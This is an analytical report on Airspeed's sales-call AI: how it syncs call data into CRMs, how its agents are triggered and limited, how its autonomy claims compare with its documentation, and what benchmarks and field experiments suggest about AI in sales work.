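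Tasks appear in a rep's CRM list only if two settings are on. An administrator controls one for the whole company, and each user controls the other. Airspeed in one place calls the user setting an "opt-in", but according to its *Task Sync*, the setting is on by default once the administrator has enabled the feature. In practice it is an opt-out, so a rep who has never opened the settings page will still find tasks in his list.

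Custom Insights need more care because the field may already have a value. By default, Airspeed appends new text with the date of the call and adds new choices to fields that allow several. It leaves existing numbers and single-choice selections unchanged. With all five settings on and these default rules, the demo changes the manufacturer's record as follows.

| Item | Before the call | After the call |
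|---|---|---|
| Note | None | "Current contract ends in September. Possible budget of $40,000 if finance director agrees. Rep to check accounting connection." |
| Task | None | "Check accounting connection and email finance manager by Thursday", assigned to the rep |
| Current supplier (text) | "Dislikes current tool" | "Dislikes current tool. 12 May: contract ends in September" |
| Required connections (several choices) | Payroll | Payroll, accounting |
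| Deal value (number) | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Deal stage (one choice) | Demo scheduled | Demo scheduled |

Under the default rules, the call updates notes, tasks and descriptive fields, but not the value and stage fields that the manager's forecast depends on. The forecast is therefore as out of date after the call as before it, and DN Capital's statement in its essay on the investment that "The CRM updates itself" is only partly true. Leaving those two fields alone is sensible because a wrong number would go straight into a total, whereas people can ignore a bad note.

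Administrators can choose to overwrite instead. The deal's value then falls to $40,000, and because the firm gives deals at the proposal stage a 50% chance, the deal would add $20,000 to the forecast instead of $30,000. If the software transcribed "forty" as "fourteen", the deal would add only $7,000. Appending also has a drawback, because after ten calls the supplier field may contain ten dated entries that somebody has to read through. One help page lists the options as overwrite, append and manual only, while another replaces "manual only" with updating the field if it is empty.

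The published defaults don't cover dates. A user who gave the product five stars on HubSpot's app marketplace in February 2026 wanted better handling of date fields. These fields can be wrong even when the software transcribes every word correctly. In the demo, the old contract ends in September and the manufacturer would have to sign the new one some weeks earlier, so copying "September" into the closing-date field would be a small mistake.

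DN Capital says Airspeed processes each conversation within 60 seconds of its ending, but doesn't say whether this is an average or a limit, or how it varies with the length of the call. Airspeed promises field updates "within minutes" on its help pages. The two claims can both be true if writing to the CRM takes longer than the analysis.

The speed makes checking harder. Airspeed's guide for new users tells reps to review the suggested field values and correct them "before syncing". But if the administrator has switched on automatic syncing, the values will usually reach the CRM while the rep is on the next call, so a manager may see a mistake before the rep can correct it. Reps can check the values first only if syncing is set to manual, which loses some of the time the product is supposed to save.

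### How often the record is wrong

A mistake at any step can leave information wrong or missing in the CRM. For example, if recording, transcription, matching, extraction and writing each succeeded 98% of the time (a hypothetical figure), independently of one another, about one call in ten would result in such an error.

User reviews give a rough idea of the product's quality. In August 2026 it averaged 4.8 out of 5 across 84 reviews on G2. In G2's own summary, five reviews praise the accuracy of the product's insights and three complain of inaccuracy. One chief executive trusts the summaries enough to skip meetings. An account executive finds the transcripts usually good enough "to get the gist" but checks them before relying on a quotation, especially after calls with background noise, strong accents or people talking over each other.

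Both users could be right, because a summary can still be useful with a few wrong words, while a single misheard number or name often ruins a CRM field, which may contain nothing else. The sample is also skewed towards happy customers. Of the 34 reviews on the first page, 12 date from four days in July 2025, which suggests the company asked people to write them.

Sacra argues that extraction errors do more damage here than in a simple note-taking tool, because the data influences forecasts, coaching and automatic messages to buyers. This seems right, since a wrong field in the database can mislead people who have never heard of the call.

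A customer could measure the error rate without Airspeed's help by comparing 100 field values with the recordings. If five were wrong, the true rate would probably be between 2% and 11%, which is precise enough to decide which fields to automate. Airspeed suggests a much easier test for new users, a call with a colleague in which they mention "a clear pain point, next step, and timeline", which shows that the connections work. A harder test would include a tentative budget, a changed date and two people with similar voices.

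### The stored context and the "context graph"

Airspeed keeps its own copy of customer information, separate from the CRM. Its help page *The Company Page* describes a record for each customer that contains a timeline of calls and emails, a list of contacts and a summary that the software rewrites after every call. Each part of the summary has a confidence score and links to the evidence for it. The help page doesn't explain how Airspeed calculates the score, so a high score may not mean that a statement is likely to be correct.

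The software can also copy chosen CRM fields each time it processes a call. Airspeed's *Tracked Fields* gives deal stage and account size as examples. The copies are dated, so the software can identify the newer of two conflicting values. This partly solves the problem that the founders left open at DeepMind. But the software misses any value that somebody enters and then changes between two calls, and it copies nothing from before the administrator set up the field.

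Other stored text affects style more than facts. Administrators can write standing instructions, such as keeping every answer concise. Glyphic's *Product Description vs. Organizational Memory* contrasts these instructions with a personal memory that adapts to each user over the first few calls.

DN Capital calls the whole store a "context graph", in which every call, email, meeting and support ticket becomes a node. In computer science, a graph is a set of items, called nodes, and the links between them. The demo would be one node, linked to the rep, the finance manager and the deal. The deal would link to the manufacturer, which would link to the security questionnaire that its IT department emails a week later.

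An agent can't read everything in such a store. A sales team that holds 2,000 half-hour calls a month, at 150 spoken words a minute, produces nine million words, so the software has to retrieve a few relevant passages. A common method is to turn each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. The software does the same with the question and picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. A search for "what did we promise about their bookkeeping software?" can then find the rep's sentence about the accounting system, even though they share few words. DN Capital says the founders worked on embeddings at DeepMind.

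A search based on similarity alone could just as easily return a promise about accounting software made to another customer. To prevent this, the software can start from the manufacturer, follow the links to its deals, calls and emails, and compare the question only with those. Links also connect things that have no words in common, such as the security questionnaire and the finance manager's September deadline. An agent needs to consider these together if the questionnaire is holding up the contract.

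Airspeed has published very little about how its own graph works. Its help pages list what users can see, but not which links the software stores, how it ranks passages or what it does when two calls contradict each other. An ordinary database with separate tables for companies, people, deals and calls could produce everything on the company page, so calling it a graph doesn't show that Airspeed has built anything unusual.

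New agents can at best search what Airspeed has captured and filed correctly, although DN Capital also writes that they start with "full knowledge of the business". In May 2026, Glyphic's software couldn't read emails logged in Salesforce through Einstein Activity Capture, Salesforce's automatic logging tool, so the agents couldn't search those emails.

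## How Airspeed's agents are set up, started and limited

A customer sets up an Airspeed agent by filling in a form that specifies what triggers it, what prompt the language model follows, and who receives the output and where. Airspeed (2026) lists typical jobs such as a weekly digest for executives, a coaching brief for a rep, or a summary of the features customers have asked for. Someone who wants a single answer can type a question in the same part of the app without saving anything.

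According to Glyphic's *Building and managing Agents* (2026), a help page from April, anyone in the customer's workspace can create an agent without writing code. They can adapt a template, fill in a blank form, or answer a few questions and let the software draft the form. New customers may get more help, since RevGenius advertises an analyst who studies how the customer already sells and configures the agents to match.

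The wording of the prompt matters here as much as it does for Custom Insights. In its collection of sample prompts, Airspeed advises customers to define terms such as "at risk" and "stale". For example, a manager looking for deals at risk could ask for open deals with no activity in 14 days, so that the model doesn't have to guess what "at risk" means.

### Five ways to start an agent

Live agents start on an automatic trigger, and on-demand agents start when somebody clicks a button. By July 2026 Airspeed had documented four automatic triggers.

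| Trigger | When the agent runs | Details passed to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | When somebody clicks "Run" | None |
| Schedule | Daily, on weekdays, weekly or monthly, at a chosen hour | None |
| Deal stage change | When a deal reaches a chosen stage, optionally only from a particular earlier stage | Old stage, new stage, deal ID, deal owner |
| After call | When Airspeed finishes processing a call, optionally only a call with certain tags | Call ID, call title |
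| Web event | When Airspeed finds news that matches a description | Summary of the news, web addresses of the sources, date |

Airspeed calls the details in the last column variables. Each is a placeholder in the prompt, such as `{{deal_id}}`, which the software replaces with a value from the event that started the agent. Airspeed (2026) warns in its guide to variables that the spelling must be exact. The software leaves an incorrect name, such as `deal_number`, in the prompt unchanged, and the space may stay blank if the event has no value to insert. The prompt would then tell the model to write about a deal without identifying it.

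Scheduled agents get no variables, so the prompt has to state the period to cover. Airspeed's *Using Scheduled Agents* (2026) describes an option that lets them read their own recent reports. A weekly report can then separate new risks from old ones, but a mistake in one report could carry over into the next. Airspeed suggests using scheduled agents for a quarterly review of won and lost deals, although the longest interval it offers is a month.

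One of Glyphic's examples in April was an alert that runs at 8 a.m. on weekdays and sends each rep a list of their open deals with no activity in 14 days. In the expense-software sale, the rep promised on Tuesday 12 May to email the finance manager by Thursday. If he forgot and nothing else happened, the alert would reach him on about 26 May, 12 days after the deadline. Liska says the buyer's sense of urgency is gone after three days. Cutting the period to two days would fill the list with healthy deals whose buyers are just busy. The firm would do better to ask for promises from recent calls that reps don't seem to have followed up by email.

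The stage-change trigger works only with Salesforce and HubSpot. Airspeed's default sync rules don't change a deal's stage after a call, so the rep normally has to do it. If a rep wins a customer on Friday but doesn't update the CRM until Wednesday, the agent starts on Wednesday. When such an agent fails to run, Airspeed (2026) tells customers in its troubleshooting guide to check, among other things, that its copy of the CRM field is up to date. Relying on an up-to-date CRM is a little awkward for a product sold partly as a fix for out-of-date ones, though reps have good reason to record wins promptly because they usually earn commission on them.

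The after-call trigger comes closest to addressing Liska's complaint about forgotten follow-ups. Airspeed's *Using After Call Agents* (2026) first suggests using the agents to draft an email after a first conversation or a demo. For the call on 12 May, the agent could draft an email with the finance manager's priorities and the September deadline, but the draft would lack the answer about her accounting system.

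The agent may be able to look that up. Airspeed's *Agent Connections* (2026) describes links to Notion, where companies keep internal documents; Pylon, which holds customer support requests; and PostHog, which records how people use a product. If the firm keeps a list of its accounting connections in Notion, the agent could add the answer to the draft. The rep would then have a finished email half an hour after the demo instead of a follow-up task on a to-do list. Airspeed recommends naming the tool in the prompt, because the agent may not search it otherwise.

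For web events, the customer writes a description of the news to watch for. Airspeed (2026), in its guide to the trigger, advises against descriptions as broad as "AI news" or as narrow as the exact wording of one press release. The expense-software firm could ask for news of changes of finance director at companies it is selling to. If the manufacturer announced a new finance director in June, the agent could connect the news to the open deal and warn the rep that the person who must approve the budget has changed. Airspeed doesn't say how often it checks the web. Giving a model web pages written by strangers also carries a security risk.

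### One result for everyone, or one for each person

With "generalized" output, the agent runs once and sends the same result to everyone on a list, which suits a report on the whole team's deals. With "individual" output, it runs separately for each selected user, uses only that person's deals and calls, and sends the result only to that person, which suits the 8 a.m. alert.

The choice between generalized and individual output greatly affects how often an agent runs. In a month with 21 working days, a weekday alert runs 21 times with generalized output but 420 times with individual output for 20 reps, assuming Airspeed counts each person's run separately. This setting alone could therefore inflate the run totals Airspeed reports.

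Agents can send results to Slack, the workplace messaging service, as a direct message or in a channel, or email them to users. Results can also stay in the app's history. The recipients are the customer's own staff, since buyers don't normally use the seller's software or belong to its Slack channels. An agent with these settings can therefore draft an email to the finance manager but can't send it to her.

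### What happens when the deal closes

Suppose the manufacturer signs on Friday 24 July for $40,000 a year. After the demo, the rep emailed the finance manager on 14 May to say that a connection to her accounting system would be ready in October. On a call on 9 June, the finance director approved the budget on condition that the American subsidiary could use the software from the first day.

The rep, Sam Porter, now moves deal 48213 from "contract sent" to "closed won", and this starts an agent that somebody at the firm set up months ago. The sample prompt for this event in Airspeed's *Using Deal Stage Change Agents* (2026) uses all four available variables. With the values filled in, the firm's shorter version reads:

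> Deal 48213 has moved from contract sent to closed won. The owner is Sam Porter. Write a handoff note for customer success covering what the customer wants, what we promised, who is involved, the risks and the next step. Link every point to the call or email it came from.

The prompt doesn't mention expense management, September or the subsidiary. The agent has to find these by searching, with the deal number as its starting point. The CRM holds the price and the contacts, and the transcripts of the two calls contain the September deadline and the finance director's condition. The October date is only in an email. Notion might supply the firm's standard checklist for new customers. A good result would look something like this:

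> Sam Porter sold this contract, worth $40,000 a year, to a manufacturer that wants to replace its current supplier before that supplier's contract ends in September (call, 12 May). The manufacturer was promised a connection to its accounting system in October (email, 14 May) and access for its American subsidiary from the first day (call, 9 June). The finance manager asked for the product, and the finance director approved the budget. The risk is that the old contract will end before the accounting connection is ready, so the next step is to agree with the finance manager how her team will manage until October.

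The line about risk is the most useful one because it identifies a problem that nobody mentioned on a call or in an email. The problem only appears when somebody compares a date from May's call with one from an email two days later, so a busy rep could easily miss it. A language model might not spot it every time either.

The worst mistake here would be to leave a promise out of the note, because it would still look complete. If the firm logged its emails through Einstein Activity Capture, which Glyphic's software couldn't read in May, the October date would be missing. The note might then list the accounting connection as an open question, and the firm would look foolish asking the customer about something it had already answered. Airspeed's list of the data its agents can use includes transcripts, CRM fields and "company history" but doesn't mention emails. The timeline on each company's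 page contains emails, so they are probably part of that history.

Airspeed recommends sending handoff notes to a shared Slack channel, where a colleague in customer success can read them instead of piecing together from the CRM what Porter promised. Somebody still has to take charge of the customer, book the first meeting and write to the finance manager, since Airspeed documents no way for the agent to do these tasks. That matters little in this case because the next step is a conversation between two people, and a well-written note gives the colleague most of what they need for it.

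### Testing, access and control

Before saving an agent, its creator can preview it on real data, which for a stage-change agent means one sample deal. If a prompt goes wrong on one deal in ten, a single preview has a 10% chance of exposing the problem, while testing ten different deals has about a 65% chance. To run the larger test, the creator can paste the prompt into the box for one-off questions, along with the numbers of ten past deals, and compare the resulting notes with what customer success later found out.

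Each saved agent has a history of the date and result of every run. According to Airspeed's *Agent sharing, history, and collaboration* (2026), users can reopen a run to ask further questions, or share it with a colleague, who can turn it into their own agent. Airspeed doesn't mention a log of which calls and records the agent read. A reviewer can check what is in a note by following the links but has no easy way to see what the agent missed.

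An agent can use only data that its owner can see, which protects private calls but has two side effects. First, two people can run the same prompt on the same deal and get different results. If Porter marked the 9 June call as private and a junior colleague owns the handoff agent, the note will omit the finance director's condition without showing that anything is missing. Second, the owner can send the result to people with less access. A sales director who can open every call might own an agent that posts to a channel of 50 people, many of whom can't open those calls. Airspeed's help pages mention no check on whether recipients have access to the material the agent used.

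Administrators can give an agent to selected users and switch it on or off for each one. Airspeed's *Managing Agents as an admin* (2026) also covers templates, which let a whole team use one version of a prompt. Rolling out an agent this way doesn't override the limits on what each person can see. Airspeed advises administrators to start with a pilot group and to decide who is responsible for the quality of the prompt and for any follow-up. If nobody is assigned to follow up, everyone who reads a warning in a Slack channel can assume that somebody else will deal with it.

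Customers can also retrieve results with their own software through an API, a set of commands that one program can send to another. Airspeed's *Using the Agent Runs API* (2026) describes two commands. The first lists runs, newest first, with a preview of each, and can narrow the list to one agent, user or call. The second fetches the full text of a single run. Neither command can start an agent or change anything. Both cover scheduled and event-triggered agents but not one-off questions.

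Airspeed suggests using the API to copy handoff notes into an internal customer success system. The expense-software firm could write a program that fetches the note on deal 48213, creates a record for the new customer and assigns it to a colleague. After Porter changed the deal's stage, all of this would happen automatically. But the firm, not Airspeed, would have to build the program and handle its errors. It would also need to guard its API key, because the results cover the whole organisation. Anyone with the key can presumably read what every user's agents have written, including notes based on private calls.

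### What Airspeed added between April and July

| | April 2026 builder page | July 2026 help pages |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Manual, schedule, deal stage change | The same, plus after call and web event |
| Variables | A few examples, including the deal's name and value | Exact lists for each trigger, without the deal's name or value |
| Sources outside calls and the CRM | Web search | Web search, Notion, Pylon and PostHog |
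| Use of earlier results | Users can reopen past runs | Scheduled agents can also read their own past results |
| Administrators | No special powers mentioned | Can assign agents and switch them on or off for each user |
| Where results go | Slack, email, app history | The same, plus retrieval through the API |

Some of the additions may be older than the pages that describe them, but a third page helps date the triggers. Airspeed's *Getting Started with Agents* (2026), last updated on 20 May, lists only schedules and deal stages as automatic triggers, so the after-call trigger seems to have been added between then and July. If so, when Airspeed announced its funding on 4 June, customers may not yet have had the trigger that best fits the chief executive's favourite example of what the product is for. This is uncertain because the API also handles results from "legacy" agent workflows, an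 older kind of automation that may have been able to run after calls.

Almost all the additions in the table give agents another way to start or more material to read. Administrators also gained control over who uses the agents, and the API gave customers another way to collect the results. None of the additions lets an agent change a record or contact a buyer.

Glyphic's *Agents*, the contents page for this part of the help centre, listed the same twelve articles six weeks later, on 24 August. None of them is about writing to the CRM or sending messages to buyers, and Airspeed doesn't appear to have announced anything since then that changes this. But it warned in May that it was changing agents from week to week, so by December the software may well do more than these pages describe.

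### Claimed and documented autonomy

Public descriptions of the product claim more than the help pages do. UKTN reported that Airspeed "deploys autonomous AI agents" that act across calls, emails, support tickets and the CRM. Like the company, The Next Web contrasted agents that act on signs from buyers with software that only alerts reps to them. In EU-Startups' *London's Airspeed raises €17.2 million Series A to build AI-powered execution layer* (2026), Liska promised "agents that close the loop".

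Two product listings are more specific. GetApp, a directory of business software, says the agents can take actions "without human input", such as starting outbound campaigns and drafting follow-up emails. An outbound campaign is a round of calls or emails to people who haven't asked to hear from the company. The email example somewhat weakens the claim, because a person still has to send the draft. RevGenius also mentions updating CRM records and "re-routing sequences". A sequence is a planned series of emails and calls to one prospect, so re-routing presumably means moving a prospect from one series to another.

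The table below compares these tasks with the July help pages, together with the sync settings that copy call information into the CRM.

| Task | What Airspeed documents | What is left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Add call summaries and tasks to the CRM | Automatic, through CRM sync | Correct mistakes |
| Fill in chosen CRM fields after a call | Automatic, through CRM sync | Correct mistakes and update fields the sync leaves alone |
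| Report on deals at risk | Automatic, by an agent | Decide what to do about them |
| Write and post a handoff note | Automatic, by an agent | Take over the customer |
| Report relevant news about a buyer | Automatic, by an agent | Decide whether to get in touch |
| Follow up with a buyer after a call | An agent drafts the email | Check it and send it |
| Coach a rep | An agent drafts notes for the manager | Talk to the rep |
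| Change a CRM field on an agent's initiative | Undocumented, though advertised | Make the change |
| Email a buyer | Undocumented | Send the email |
| Start an outbound campaign or re-route a sequence | Undocumented, though advertised | Do it in other software |
| Change anything in Notion, Pylon or PostHog | Ruled out for Agent Connections | Make the change |

The simplest explanation for the gap is that the listings use "agents" to mean the whole product. Airspeed does update the CRM by itself after a call, but through sync settings that an administrator chooses in advance. RevGenius mentions a "two-way sync that writes to your CRM fields" a few lines above its claim that agents update records, so both statements may refer to the same feature. The difference matters to buyers because a sync setting always puts the same kind of answer into the same field, so an administrator can predict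 what it will change. An agent that could choose which fields to change would be more flexible but much harder to check.

Airspeed's overview leaves open whether its agents can write to a CRM. Asked there whether agents can update the CRM or connected tools, Airspeed answers that their abilities depend on how it has set up the customer's workspace, and that Agent Connections are read-only. That rule doesn't cover the CRM, because Airspeed treats CRM data as part of its own product and the connections as an addition to it. Some customers may have agents that can write to the CRM, perhaps configured by the analyst RevGenius mentions, but Airspeed hasn't published instructions for such agents or said what limits apply.

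Airspeed made stronger claims for its agents in its press release of 20 May than on the help page it updated the same day. The press release described AI as moving "from surfacing insights to executing work with agents", while the help page told customers that agents let them "ask questions and run analyses". In comments carried by CFOtech UK, Georgia Zhang of Atlassian Ventures contrasted agents that act with "chat that summarizes", yet summaries are a large part of what Airspeed suggests its agents should produce. Thomas Rubens of DN Capital was more careful in the same article, saying that the agents "help teams execute faster", which they can do without acting alone.

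Liska was also more modest when he spoke to GTMnow. He said software should take over account research, CRM updates and "prepping" the business case, the follow-up email and the handover. Airspeed's after-call agent prepares follow-ups. He also described "corrective actions", in which Airspeed might suggest that a rep bring in the finance chief because finance chiefs blocked similar deals in the past. Acting on the suggestion is still up to the rep. Liska doesn't expect AI to replace reps, and he wants to leave it to them to notice things like hesitation in the voice of a supporter at the buyer's company.

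By Liska's standard for AI-native software, the handoff agent does reasonably well at making decisions. A person chose the trigger, the questions and the Slack channel, but the model decides what to search for, which remarks count as promises and which dates conflict. It can act by posting a message for colleagues, but Airspeed documents no way for it to do anything the manufacturer would notice.

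Having the agent draft follow-up emails and the rep send them may be the right limit for now. If a transcript records "forty thousand" as "fourteen thousand", a rep who reads the draft will probably catch it, whereas an automatic email would give the buyer the wrong price. The drawback is that the follow-up still depends on the rep, and the original problem was that reps didn't send it. But checking and sending a good draft might take two minutes, compared with fifteen to write the email, and a rep with five calls in a day is much more likely to find two minutes.

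### Guardrails and evaluations

Most of Airspeed's documented safeguards control what an agent can see and how many messages it sends. Customers can limit an after-call agent to certain tags, keep its results in the app's history while they test it, or send a stage-change agent's results to a review channel before sharing them more widely. These steps should prevent a badly designed agent from annoying a whole sales team. The limits on data access and the read-only connections reduce the damage if something goes wrong.

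Airspeed relies mainly on customers to ensure accuracy, telling them to ask for quotations, dates and examples in their prompts so that readers can verify the result. This is sound advice, but the model that writes the note also picks the evidence, and it can attach a real quotation to a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. Airspeed's agent pages don't describe an automatic check that promises in a handoff note match the transcript, or an approval step for actions such as changing a record. The documented agents hardly need an approval step, because a person has to act on whatever they write, but an agent that wrote to the CRM or emailed buyers would need one.

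Airspeed uses its own tests to choose a model for each job, and RevGenius advertises "continuous evaluation against your data", but Airspeed doesn't appear to have published any results. Comparing models also shows only which one performs best, while most buyers want to know whether it is accurate enough to use. If three models found 60%, 65% and 70% of the promises on a set of calls, Airspeed would be right to choose the third, but the handoff notes would still leave out 30% of what reps had promised.

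For handoff notes, it would be much more informative to know what share of real promises the notes include and what share of the listed promises somebody actually made. Suppose a firm's reps made 200 promises over 50 deals, and the agent listed 190, of which 170 were real. The notes would include 85% of the real promises, and 89% of the listed promises would be real. The 30 missing promises would probably do more harm than the 20 false ones, because a reader can check a listed promise by following its link, but a missing promise has no link.

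## How well AI does sales work in tests and field trials

The evidence for Airspeed's agents comes from the company, its investors and its customers, and none of it compares reps who use the agents with similar reps who don't. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the product. In the studies below, researchers tested other AI systems on much the same work, such as finding facts in a CRM, changing records and helping salespeople sell. The results only indicate which parts of Airspeed's pitch are plausible.

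### Tests in a simulated CRM

For *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues at Salesforce's AI research group set up two imaginary companies in Salesforce's software. One sold to businesses and had 29,101 invented records, and the other sold to consumers and had 54,569. Two thirds of the professionals who tried the business-to-business version rated it realistic or highly realistic.

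The test has 19 kinds of task, with 100 questions of each kind for each company. Some tasks require a calculation from the database, and others follow a set workflow, such as sending a support case to the right queue. Others involve checking a quote against company rules. The tasks closest to what Airspeed's agents do involve finding information in emails and call transcripts.

In the single-turn version, the model got the whole question at once. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 54% at the business-to-business company and 58% at the consumer one. At the business-to-business company, it scored 83% on workflows but 35% on finding and interpreting text. In the multi-turn version, another language model played a user who gave the details bit by bit, and Gemini's averages fell to 35% and 30%. Huang and colleagues read 20 of Gemini's failed conversations and found that in nine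 of them it hadn't obtained all the information it needed.

The single-turn scores are more relevant to an Airspeed agent that starts from a trigger, because it gets only one instruction. It avoids the difficulty of a long conversation, but it also can't ask a manager what "at risk" means.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the models would protect confidential information by posing as customers and asking for other customers' contact details, internal sales figures and unpublished pricing rules. With the standard instructions, no model refused more than 3% of the time. When the researchers added an explicit confidentiality rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 24% of single-turn requests, but its score on ordinary customer questions fell from 39% to 33%. This weakness would matter a great deal for an agent that wrote to buyers, but it matters less for Airspeed's documented agents, which write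 to staff at the company using them.

The models in that test date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date. The newest scores come from *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), also by a Salesforce team and published on 2 December. Its 555 tasks cover nine areas, including travel, payments and customer support. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated user and usually has to change a database. It passes only if everything the task specifies is right, which can include the actions, their order, the reply and the final state of the records. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best of 16 models, passing 83.6% of the tasks. The two weakest each passed 64.3%.

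Agents have improved since 2025, but comparing 84% with 35% exaggerates how much. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small, cheap OpenAI model from April 2025, tied for last place but still passed 64% of the new tasks. Those tasks are therefore probably easier, perhaps partly because the surrounding software gives the model only the tools for one kind of job at a time. The best systems can probably now beat 84%, though, because Banerjee and colleagues ran the models at a low reasoning setting and used the newer GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 only to play users in a side experiment.

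Only 18 of the tasks concern sales. They are based on an agent for sales development reps, the junior staff who look for prospects. *Salesforce Koa* (2026) describes what looks like an earlier version of the benchmark, with 97 tasks and the same kind of agent. GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 18 sales tasks, and most of the other models passed between 15 and 17. Eighteen tasks are too few to conclude much from, since a model that fails one such task in seven on average could still pass them all by luck.

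In 650 of the roughly 6,400 runs with a reply to judge, the agent's reply passed but the task failed. In one of these, an agent charged a customer $15.50 twice, and only a check of the database revealed it, because the customer's loyalty points had doubled from 155 to 310. Airspeed documents no way for its agents to change a record, so they shouldn't cause that sort of damage. They could still write a handoff note that reads well but leaves out a promise.

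### How errors add up

A handoff note takes more steps than a CRM update, so more can go wrong. In the expense-software sale, the software has to record the calls, transcribe them, identify the speakers, file the calls under the right deal and detect that the deal has closed. The agent then has to find the relevant calls, find the relevant emails, pick out the promises, compare the dates and write the note. If each of these ten steps succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds 0.98¹⁰ of the time, or about 82%. A firm that closes 100 deals would then get about 18 faulty notes.

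Making one of the ten steps perfect only raises the share of correct notes to 83%. To get 98% of the notes right without any checking, every step would have to succeed 99.8% of the time. Checking the finished work is often easier. The last column below assumes that a check catches four out of five faulty results and that someone corrects them.

| Success rate of each step | Ten steps, no check | Ten steps, then a check |
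|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 92% |
| 98% | 82% | 96% |
| 99% | 90% | 98% |
| 99.8% | 98% | 99.6% |

A human reviewer catches some kinds of error more reliably than others. Suppose nine of the 18 faulty notes contain a wrong statement and the other nine leave something out. A colleague who reads the notes and follows the links might catch 80% of the wrong statements but only 10% of the omissions. About ten faulty notes would then remain, compared with the four estimated from the table. To find omissions, the reviewer needs a separate source, such as a list of every promise made on the calls. The rep who made the promises is also a better reviewer than the colleague who receives the note.

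Assuming that errors are independent can overstate how many calls are affected, because a bad phone line can spoil the transcript, the speaker labels and the list of promises all at once. If every error fell on the same 2% of deals, the notes would be right for the other 98%.

But errors that cluster are also harder to fix by trying again. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed an average of 85.5% of the tasks over three complete runs of CRM-Agent-Bench. If its results on each task had been independent between runs, it would have passed 63% of the tasks all three times. It passed 78% all three times, so it tended to fail on the same tasks. Asking the same model to check its own work may therefore help less than expected from the table. A customer can still benefit by finding out which jobs go wrong and leaving those to people.

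### What happened when salespeople got AI help

Krakowski, Haftor and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, compared groups of salespeople at a multinational pharmaceutical company. Those who got the standard version of an AI tool booked 20% fewer meetings with doctors and other decision-makers and sold 20% less than those who worked as usual, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *AI that fits your personality boosts sales meetings by 40 percent*. A third group got the same tool, but with procedures, decision-making authority, training and incentives that suited how each person preferred to work. They booked 40% more meetings and sold 16% more.

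No group got the new training and incentives without the AI, so some of the 16% may be due to those changes rather than the software. The loss in the standard group is more worrying for a company like Airspeed, because a firm that gives every rep the same agents from a template, without changing how the reps work, resembles that group more closely. Interviews and other qualitative evidence suggest that salespeople in the standard group had become unsure about their own role and the tool's.

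AI can help salespeople just by telling them where to focus. At a large Chinese insurance agency, an AI estimated each consumer's demand for insurance from their activity on social media advertisements. The sellers could already see that activity, but in a randomized experiment, Liu (2024) found that those who also got the estimates sold 14% more because they concentrated on likely buyers. An Airspeed agent does something fairly similar when it reads calls the rep could have read and lists the deals that need attention.

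Strong sellers gained most when an AI took over the routine part of selling credit cards by phone. Luo, Jia and colleagues explain in *From Mundane to Creative* that a chatbot made the first contact and human telemarketers tried to persuade the people who showed interest. The experiment assigned 3,144 customers to 40 telemarketers, who worked with or without the chatbot. With the chatbot, they answered 2.33 times as many questions outside their script and sold almost twice as often, according to the Fox School of Business's *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity*. The best sellers used their extra conversations to invent new scripts. The weaker ones had more serious customers and said they felt nervous and demoralized.

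Customer support shows the opposite pattern. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study in which AI suggestions during customer conversations raised support staff's productivity by 15% on average and by up to 30% among the less experienced. The most experienced of the 5,172 staff gained less and sometimes did worse work, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

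Whether AI helps stronger or weaker reps more seems to depend on which part of the job it does. If it handles the easy part, reps spend their day on the hard part, which favors those who are good at it. Suggesting what to say helps beginners more, because they can copy experts, while experts learn little. Airspeed does some of both. But its note-writing saves time without making the remaining conversations harder, as screening out uninterested customers would, so that part of the product is less likely to put weaker reps at a disadvantage.

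### Does coaching help average performers?

Laplace says Airspeed's coaching makes average performers "improve quickly". Randomized field experiments with a different AI coach support part of this. *Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents* (Luo, Qin and Fang, 2020) compared that coach with human managers. Middle-ranked sellers benefited more from the AI than those at the top and bottom, according to Fox School of Business' *The impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI) coaches on sales agents*. Combining the AI with a human coach solved the problems for both the top and bottom groups.

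That result is encouraging for Airspeed, whose documented coaching agent drafts notes for a manager to discuss with the rep. However, it comes from an older kind of AI and doesn't measure the quality of Airspeed's advice, which Laplace calls "real-time guidance". Copying a firm's best salespeople may also fail, because what they do differently is not necessarily why they sell more. If the best reps bring up price late, for example, it may be because they get the largest customers, who take longer to reach the subject, in which case teaching other reps to wait would achieve nothing.

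Poor advice can harm people who can't recognize it. In an experiment with hundreds of small business owners in Kenya, access to an AI adviser raised revenues and profits by 15% for strong performers but cut them by nearly 10% for those already struggling. The weaker owners had followed generic or misleading suggestions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. Advice drawn from a firm's own calls should be less generic. On balance, Laplace's claim is plausible for a sales team's middle performers, especially where managers stay involved, but for Airspeed itself it remains an investor's impression.

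### AI that sells by itself

AI can increase online retail sales without a salesperson. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) covers seven randomized experiments at one online retailer, each with between 30,000 and 13 million subjects. The results ranged from no detectable effect to a 16.3% rise in sales, which came from a chatbot that answered questions before purchase. The comparison group had no such service, so the result doesn't show that the chatbot was better than a person.

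In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) compared his company's AI agent, Javo, with human staff on 20 websites with staffed chat. Of the people who chatted with Javo, 11.26% went on to buy or become a qualified lead, compared with 11.20% for human staff. A conversation cost $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with staff. He also reports that Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10%, compared with no agent, on the 85 websites in the study that took orders or bookings.

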